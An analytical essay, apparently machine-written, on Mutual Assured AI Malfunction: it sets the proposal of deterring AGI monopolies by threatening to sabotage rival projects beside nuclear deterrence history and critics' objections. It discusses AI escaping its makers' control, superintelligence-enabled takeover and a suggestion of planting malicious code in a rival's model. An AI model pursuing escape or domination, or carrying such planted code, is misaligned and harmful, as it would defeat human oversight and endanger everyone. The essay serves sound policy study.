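# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the use of nuclear deterrence ideas in the AGI race

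## Nuclear stability and the first comparisons with AGI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states racing to build the most powerful AI hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that could make its owner dominant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea and modelled its name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

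The race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, though writers define the threshold differently. Many of them expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state is about to build an AI that could dominate all others, what will its rivals do, and can fear of their response hold everyone back? Nuclear strategists spent decades on similar questions, and people who worry about AGI have borrowed different ideas from them since at least 2014.

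### What kept the nuclear standoff stable

To deter someone is to make an act less attractive by worsening its likely outcome for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, explains how this works in *Refining MAIM* (2025). One party sets a red line and threatens to respond if the other party crosses it. The threat works only if the other party believes that the deterrer can carry it out and would do so despite the harm to itself. Arming an ally threatened with invasion is deterrence by denial, because it makes the invasion likely to fail. Threatening sanctions is deterrence by punishment, because the invader would end up worse off even if the invasion succeeded.

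Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers rested on the threat of punishment, since neither could stop a large missile attack. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which an attack by either side leads to the attacker's own destruction. It requires each side to have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first attack. A large arsenal is not enough if the enemy could destroy its bombers and missiles on the ground, because the threat to retaliate would then be empty. Submarines provide the most secure second strike because they are hard to find.

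Forces of this kind also create crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first, even at the height of a confrontation. Two states with powerful but vulnerable arsenals lack it, because each knows that the other might strike first and so has a reason to strike now. An attack made out of that fear is pre-emptive, since the attacker believes that an assault on itself is imminent. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no assault is imminent. In the late 1940s, some Americans and Britons favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In an AI race the fear is mostly of the preventive kind, because a rival that is training a model is not about to attack anyone, but other states worry about the position it will hold afterwards.

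This reasoning implies that missile defences can be destabilising, and the superpowers acted on it. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defensive sites with no more than 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol cut that to one site. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. One hundred perfect interceptors would stop only a tenth of an opening attack of 1,000 missiles, but they would stop all 100 missiles that the victim could still fire back. A limited defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and a rival who sees one being built has reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire them early.

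Hendrycks and colleagues read the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a decision by both superpowers to safeguard their vulnerability to each other. The treaty is weaker evidence of such a choice than it seems, because neither side had a shield that could have stopped a full attack, which made missile defences easier to give up. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to build such a shield, never produced an impermeable defence despite heavy spending. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted a limited defence.

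### The Baruch Plan and international control

Long before the nuclear standoff became stable, the United States conditionally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the country on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the other delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons on governing AI.

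Baruch started from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had prepared that spring. The consultants thought inspection alone would never be enough. They proposed that an international authority own all the world's fissionable raw material and carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would also spread its plants across countries so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement more than on immediate punishment.

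Baruch made the plan harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, on an unstated date. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviets would have to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all atomic weapons first, within three months, and keeping the veto. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

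Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control, and many American officials supported the plan only as long as they had to give up nothing. Two other obstacles would face any similar scheme. Disarmament has to proceed in stages, and every possible order of stages favours somebody. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side also make the other more vulnerable to attack, since a list of Soviet atomic plants was also a list of targets.

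AI governance writers still take some encouragement from the Baruch Plan, because a proposal that would normally have sounded naive became the official policy of the only state with the bomb, and hard-headed people backed it, if only for a while. Others had looked to the plan for lessons before them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* after the Moscow arms agreements, which included the ABM Treaty, as Congress looked ahead to the next round of talks. More recently, *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, applies the history to superintelligence, though its author is unsure which lessons matter most.

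Zaidi and Dafoe draw a lesson about international control, but they also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies build AI, outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than an advance in software, and there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. Another difference bears directly on deterrence. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second strike, because a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads and can feel safe with fewer than its rival. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind in AI. If they are right, a state that is behind in AI cannot reach the kind of security that made MAD tolerable, and every further advance by the leader gives it a new reason for alarm.

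### Monopoly, accident and enforcement

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had already made a general case for alarm in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination, and asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would get one. His historical example was the American nuclear monopoly. The United States might have tried to make it permanent by threatening, and if necessary attacking, every other country's bomb programme. It might also have given up the monopoly in exchange for a strong world authority that alone held nuclear weapons, roughly as Baruch proposed. Bostrom thought that uncertainty and the costs of a takeover tend to restrain human governments, but doubted that they would restrain a superintelligent machine. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum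 and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), still cite the book for the claim that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

The American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that a technological lead gives a decisive advantage. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Secretary of State James Byrnes, at first a hawk on the subject, came to support international control in late 1945 after he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in 1949. This history does not refute Bostrom, who argues that superintelligence could open a much wider gap than fission did, and much faster. But it does mean that the case for a decisive advantage has to rest on claims about AI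 rather than on the nuclear precedent.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, drew on nuclear weapons for a different warning. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he told the American military that superiority is not the same as security. He wrote that deterrence is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents", since fear of retaliation cannot prevent a mistake. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to states with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, so the leading state can be harmed by other states' accidents with technology it invented. Danzig therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties.

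His lesson is that the danger is shared, which changes the opening question. A rival's good intentions don't protect a state if the rival's AI system might escape its makers' control. Trusting the rival would be enough reason to tolerate its project only if AI threatened no one except those its owner chose to attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, held an extreme version of that fear. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, he called for an international moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used to train AI. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed members should also accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop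 large training runs. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, and that they should go ahead even if the offending country had nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to Baruch's sure punishment than to MAD. He wanted one rule for everybody, and told governments to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests. The threat of a strike would enforce a treaty, whereas in a pure standoff threats would have to restrain states without one. The threat would work only if somebody could see the dangerous level of capability coming and a strike could prevent it, conditions that MIRI later spelled out. Governments would also have to share Yudkowsky's belief that a large enough training run could kill everyone. Otherwise, few opponents would believe that those governments would risk nuclear war over a data center.

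### The case for winning

By 2024 the monopoly had become a goal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence first. He drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress decades of weapons research into that time. He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrents. Better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, leaving the other side unable to launch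 a second strike.

From this he concludes that the democracies need a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, part of which they could spend making the technology safe. Once they had clearly won, they would offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for limits on the spread of the technology. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he says ultimately rests on American military power.

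In his notes, he observes that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who began a crash programme would have gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, since the first state to break the rules could overpower everyone else. He rejects an agreement to hold back from superintelligence because he thinks it would be unstable in the same way. In another note he predicts "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before the leader pulls irreversibly ahead. The idea of sabotage between AI rivals was therefore in print, as a danger, nine months before *Superintelligence Strategy*. His own plan depends on China waiting while the American lead becomes unbeatable, but the incentive he describes would give China a reason not to wait.

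Some scholars doubt that superintelligence could negate a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, whose view is that states could thwart such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that even a groundless fear of losing the deterrent could leave states quick to strike in a crisis. That seems right, because crisis stability depends on what each side believes about its own vulnerability. Disagreement among experts will not reassure a government that expects to lose its second-strike capability next year.

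In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The nuclear lesson here is simply that whoever builds the weapon first gains the advantage. But the original Manhattan Project ran in secret during a war, and the German and Japanese bomb programmes never got far.

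Hendrycks and colleagues object that an AI Manhattan Project could not be kept secret as the original was. Satellites would detect the compound, and a large fraction of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They also argue that China would not stand by while the United States either gained control of a superintelligence or lost control of one. They note that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence, and propose that states treat AI as though it had already reached the deterrence stage.

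## How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang came to that proposal from different backgrounds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit working on catastrophic AI risks, and advises Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Schmidt had spent years advising the US government on technology, and Wang was still chief executive of Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview from that month, Hendrycks attributed the timing to AI's rapid improvement at software engineering and other work that takes a lot of reasoning, and to a contest between the United States and China so close that neither could count on a large lead.

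### Why a rival would want to stop the project

The argument starts from an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. In theory, those copies would do the work of a million people. Hendrycks and colleagues claim a much smaller effect, arguing that even if the recursion made overall progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a single year. This lower figure leaves ample room for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. The premise would fail if the recursion ran out of improvements before it had put its owner far ahead.

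If a state built a superintelligence and kept control of it, it would have a strategic monopoly, an advantage large enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents and leave them at its mercy. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI might expose submarines and stop a second strike, much as Aschenbrenner had predicted. Aschenbrenner treated such inventions as reasons for America to win the race, while Hendrycks and colleagues consider how they would look to Russia or China. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the ability to invent new weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any single weapon. They also doubt that promises would help, since an American assurance that the superintelligence was only for peaceful use would do little to reassure Russia.

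If the builder loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder and its allies. A race makes that more likely because governments will accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing for superintelligence, faced with the prospect of domination by a rival, would tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

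The comparison is weak because physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere, while nobody has an equivalent calculation for a recursion. The lack of one hardly makes a race safer, since each government can believe whichever estimate suits it. Hendrycks put the chance of AI ending in catastrophe at about 50 per cent in the March 2025 interview, down from about 80 per cent some years earlier.

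The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents these two outcomes as a dilemma. Rivals suffer whether the builder keeps control or loses it, so they have reason to disable the project. They don't have to settle the technical dispute about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. One reader of Hendrycks (2025), *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, considered it a big selling point that a government only has to believe artificial superintelligence (ASI) is possible.

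Oscar Delaney makes this premise about belief more precise in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In Delaney's version, China must expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power.

The dilemma gives a rival good reason to fear waiting, but attacking could still be worse because the builder could retaliate. Sabotage makes sense only if the rival expects the sabotage and any retaliation to do less harm than the finished project would. The argument is powerful and frightening because a government that believes the alternative is permanent subjection or extinction may accept a great deal of harm.

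In the last step, the threat of sabotage gives states a reason for restraint. A state gains little by making a bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to disable its project before the project succeeds. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that accompanied the paper, describes a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken American laboratories and is about to begin a recursion. It suggests that the United States might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American project.

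In MAD, the attacker suffers retaliation after it has attacked. A maiming attack, the paper's term for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, would come before the project succeeded, so MAIM works more by denial than by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, saying that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They call it pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Both cases are closer to prevention than pre-emption, because no attack is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that pursuing total dominance can count as an act of war, and that sabotage is then self-defence.

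### The escalation ladder and the trouble with bunkers

*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks the actions a government could take against a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which lets a government learn what its rival is building but disables nothing. Covert sabotage by insiders or hackers comes next, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and then physical strikes on data centers. The top rung is broader hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI.

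Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because a state could stop a project by milder means. Their inclusion on the ladder still attracted attention. The LessWrong reader who picked out the launch post for wider notice praised the authors for discussing them openly, and others recalled how people had mocked Yudkowsky for proposing airstrikes in TIME two years earlier. Yudkowsky described one drastic response to one kind of violation, whereas a state using the ladder has several options and can show alarm early and stop before anybody dies.

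Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tried to protect its project from sabotage would fall behind. Data centers above ground cannot withstand modern missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and have to get rid of an enormous amount of heat. A bunker would also offer no protection against a disloyal employee or a hacker, and rivals could interfere during the extra years of construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply chain for advanced AI chips for months or years.

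The delay is a better argument against burying data centers than the expense. In the interview, Hendrycks spoke of a "trillion dollar data center" as something an AI Manhattan Project might build. By that standard, several hundred billion dollars is not prohibitive for a government that believes it is buying control of the world. Losing several years would be a much bigger problem, though less of one if its rivals were burying their data centers too instead of building above ground.

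Hendrycks advises American AI companies against trying to keep out a superpower's spies. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he asks them to focus on terrorists and insiders instead, because security against a determined state is a "remarkably daunting task" and less important. He told Frazier that achieving such security would take many years and that companies would lose much of their workforce. He also thinks it would make the standoff less stable, since a rival that cannot see into a project may assume the worst.

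He cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory to inspect military sites. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the rivals accepted that much openness only after the Cold War had ended. Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused them, and states did not sign the treaty until 1992.

### Upkeep and the way out

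Hendrycks and colleagues think states will have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want an agreement not to fortify AI projects, which would keep each side vulnerable, as the ABM Treaty did. If a state then began to bury its largest data centers, it would signal that it meant to break away.

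The location of data centers also affects the risk of escalation. Hendrycks borrows the phrase "city avoidance" from nuclear strategy, in which planners came to prefer military bases to cities as targets. An attack on a power plant that supplies only a remote data center would stop the AI project and little else. If the plant also supplied a city, the attack would cut power to homes and hospitals, and the victim would be much more likely to escalate.

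The most ambitious measures would rely on consent instead of spying. States that can sabotage each other's projects can use that power to demand inspections, and Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could carry out some of them. An AI inspector might examine a project's code and report a single bit of information, whether the project complied, without revealing how it worked. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes joint off-switches, which would allow more than one state to halt a project without attacking it. In the meantime, it recommends that governments get better at cyberattacks so that they need not resort to missiles.

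None of these measures would stop ordinary AI development. Hendrycks expects companies to continue as fast as they can, and states to compete in robotics, drones and AI chips. The threat applies to projects that could upset the balance of power, above all a recursion. Hendrycks doubts that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would lead one superpower to sabotage another, since both would mainly worry about terrorists getting hold of it.

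"Superintelligence Strategy" presents the standoff as temporary. If humanity decides to attempt an intelligence recursion, the paper recommends doing so slowly and under multilateral supervision, without the pressure that makes governments accept high risks. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might tolerate such a project if it were multilateral or came with clear benefit-sharing, though only "much later on". Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable form of deterrence.

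Nuclear deterrence has no equivalent of this ending, since nobody plans to eventually use the weapons under supervision. The ending is closer to the international authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and it would raise the same problem of who gives up what first. The supervisors would have to agree on how slow the recursion should be, and each government would know that whoever understood the process best might be able to copy it at home.

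### The rest of the strategy and the alternatives to it

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. It adds nonproliferation because deterrence cannot restrain terrorists, who have no major AI project to lose. Governments would track AI chips much as they track uranium, protect the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained AI) from theft, and get companies to build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness covers AI-enabled weapons, legal rules for AI agents, help with the disruption that automation causes, and domestic chip factories in case China invades or blockades Taiwan. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the chip controls as ordinary policy and calls deterrence "the big proposal". The parts partly conflict, because chip tracking would help states see who could start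 a recursion, while the push for more chips and better military AI would bring each state closer to being able to start one.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend this combination against three alternatives. They reject a hands-off strategy, with no restrictions on AI companies, chips or models, because it would let hostile states and terrorists acquire dangerous capabilities. A moratorium would halt development, either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous ability. They object that militaries want those abilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. They also reject a monopoly strategy, such as an American AI Manhattan Project, because they expect rivals to sabotage it.

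The case against monopoly is the most convincing of the three because it requires only that rivals would be afraid. A supporter of a moratorium could answer the verification objection by pointing out that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also calls for inspections that do not yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary governments would not accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to develop ways to do this. Much of the disagreement is therefore about order, since Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat first and the agreement later, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an agreement enforced by threats.

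### A forecast or a recommendation

MAIM's proponents have written that "MAIM is the default", which suggests that states will end up in this standoff whether or not anyone recommends it. Elsewhere they place it further off. Hendrycks's launch summary says states are "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in TIME the proponents expect that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was "describing where the world might be at later", and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. According to a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the journalist Robert Wright has argued that, on current projections, a rational adversary of the United States should already have begun its sabotage.

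If states were going to reach a stable standoff by default, they would hardly need upkeep measures such as negotiating inspections, moving their data centers and promising not to build them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja try to resolve this by describing the default as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack when they think they must, and saying that the recommended measures would turn it into something more stable. On this account, they forecast only the urge to sabotage, and the orderly standoff is something they recommend. This is the most defensible reading of the proposal, but it concedes that stable deterrence is not the default, because states that attack without warning or agreed limits do not amount to a stable deterrence regime.

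Other writers have read the paper as a forecast, a proposal, or both. Delaney treats it as a forecast and breaks it into claims about what China and the United States would do. MIRI treats MAIM as a proposed regime in which countries would limit AI development at home and threaten sabotage to make their rivals do the same. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, describes MAIM both as "a grim equilibrium" that rests on credible threats and as a framework intended to fill a strategic vacuum.

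The campaign to promote the paper supports reading it as a recommendation. In TIME, Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the United States "must make clear" that any destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and they call for more surveillance of rivals' AI programmes. A spokesman for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". Hendrycks told Frazier that he wanted "something lying around" for when officials began to ask what to do about AI.

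The paper denies, in its list of frequently asked questions, that it advocates attacks. This is consistent with the rest of the paper, since one can recommend a threat while hoping that nobody will ever have to carry it out, as nuclear strategists did. But the denial is less reassuring than it seems, because a government that followed the advice would have to prepare the attacks and be ready to order them to make the threat believable.

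The wording of the executive summary shows the same uncertainty. In the launch post, states that want to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the paper, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The launch wording describes prevention, in which a state disables its rival's project without needing to persuade anyone. The paper's wording describes deterrence, which works only if the rival heeds the threat. It also limits the targets to destabilizing projects, leaving out those that merely compete. The argument's central dilemma supports the launch wording at least as well, because it explains why a state would want to attack but doesn't settle whether a warning would be enough.

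The reader who promoted the launch post on LessWrong complained that the paper presented outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable, as Aschenbrenner had, and seemed meant to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. This matters more here than in most policy papers because deterrence depends on what governments believe, and officials who accept the forecast could help make it come true. But a government that is sure its rivals will sabotage its project may either hold back or decide that a bunker to protect the project is worth the money.

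## Whether the threat of sabotage could deter a state

A government's decision to hold back or build the bunker depends on how believable the threat is and how much the government stands to lose. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and explain where it lies. The rival also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gains from crossing the line, and the target must respond to costs and benefits, though it need not be perfectly rational. Abecassis doubts that MAIM can meet these conditions as proposed. Hendrycks and Khoja answered him and other critics five months later, in September 2025.

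### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks proposes an intelligence recursion as the red line, and he expects it to take months and be visible to rivals. Abecassis objects that a rival that waited for a recursion to begin would be reacting as late as it possibly could. If the recursion took only days or weeks, the rival might not learn of it until it was over. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it.

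Even if a recursion took months, rivals would have less time than it seems, because in those months spies have to notice it, analysts have to convince a head of government, and the sabotage has to work. A slower recursion would make all of this easier, but Delaney points out that if it were too slow, the leading state might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

A state could also approach the line without obviously crossing it, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis expects AI to speed up researchers' work smoothly, so that no single step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by not counting research as a recursion if AI only assists people. But a laboratory could stay within this rule by keeping a few employees to approve decisions that its AIs had in effect already made.

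As of December 2026, AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If that is right, governments have about a year to agree on what kind of AI development would provoke sabotage.

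Drawing the line at models that could run a recursion, even if nobody has started one, creates other problems. A company that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to. Developers cannot reliably predict their next model's abilities, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. Abecassis adds that a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what spies had heard the developers say.

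Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also restrain people. They concede that "AGI" is too vague to work as a threshold, but they think governments could start with a rough one and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show what a state refused to accept.

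Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, warns that an explicit red line may let an opponent safely go right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent well away (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

The power grid is still a poor comparison. Everybody would know that a blackout had happened, even if nobody knew in advance how large a blackout would lead to war, whereas a recursion could begin without any outsider noticing. Ambiguity may make a government cautious, but only about acts it expects its rival to detect. A court can also settle disagreements about what "reasonable" means, but no court can do that for Washington and Beijing.

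Under MAIM, a state that cannot see enough of a rival's AI work is supposed to threaten sabotage to make the rival accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. The state could instead threaten harmless AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

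Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with espionage and develop into inspections later. They add that a rival that rejects demands for transparency has shown its intentions. This partly resolves the circularity, because other states can easily see a refusal even when a recursion is hard to detect. But a state that acted on a refusal would be threatening sabotage without knowing whether the project was dangerous.

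### What rivals can see

In an essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that espionage can reveal enough about a rival's progress. He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centers, because progress may come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

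A recursion might not require any new buildings. A company could start one on chips it had been using to serve customers, and satellite images would show the same data center giving off the same heat. Outsiders would need a well-placed informant or hacker to tell the difference. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each somewhat decentralized. He also expects states to spread false information to make themselves look further behind than they are. A rival could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

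Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that the deterrent would work, because a government that expects its project to stay hidden has little reason to fear sabotage.

Their better argument is that security at most laboratories is too lax to keep out a well-resourced state. Arnold agrees about American laboratories but thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate, although leading Chinese companies reveal something by releasing models openly. China's threats against American projects would therefore rest on better information than American threats against Chinese ones. This imbalance helps deterrence while the United States is ahead, because China is then the state that needs to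 make threats, but it would leave Washington badly placed if a Chinese laboratory took the lead without warning.

### Whether sabotage stops a project

Abecassis thinks that even a state that found the project in time could only slow it down. Engineers measure a model's performance throughout training, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to a version saved before it began. Malware that destroyed hardware would have to work on different kinds of chips run by different organisations, and operators could limit the damage by turning off the power. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. He says it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have affected. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

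Air strikes on nuclear programmes have a mixed record. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel had more success in Syria, which never rebuilt the reactor that Israeli aircraft destroyed in 2007.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, including Fordow, which lies under a mountain. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes set Iran's nuclear program back by up to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment had suggested a few months. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran, and the strikes support their case in one respect, since burying Fordow did not keep it safe from attack. The comparison gives less support to the idea that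 the threat of attack deters, because Iran had known for years that such an attack was possible and had enriched uranium anyway, though it stopped short of building a bomb.

AI projects may be easier to disrupt than nuclear ones, because the best chips come from very few suppliers. Delaney also suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or claim that it had, so that the United States would not trust the model with military work. The most destructive option he considers is exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, which might set American AI back by years but would damage electronics and the power grid across much of the country. Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is credible, partly because an attacker would face hundreds of targets.

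Tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, also suggest that sabotage would delay AI development rather than stop it. Abecassis draws on two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, but both continued at a slower pace. He had not come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small. The outcome of any such game also depends partly on what its organisers assume sabotage can do.

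A delay might be enough for the saboteur. Suppose one state is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by a year. Its rival is now six months ahead, and the first state has lost its chance of a monopoly. But the first state now has a reason to sabotage its rival, and if both sides continue this way, they end up in the slower race seen in the exercises rather than showing restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable case for the value of sabotage, but it lowers the standard from deterring a project to hindering it.

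### Whether a government would go through with it

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would recognise the danger in time. They note that people regard training an AI as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. To reverse that judgement, leaders would have to be highly confident that superintelligence could be decisive, not merely accept that it might be. Abecassis asks why nobody has yet visibly gone beyond export controls to stop a rival's progress.

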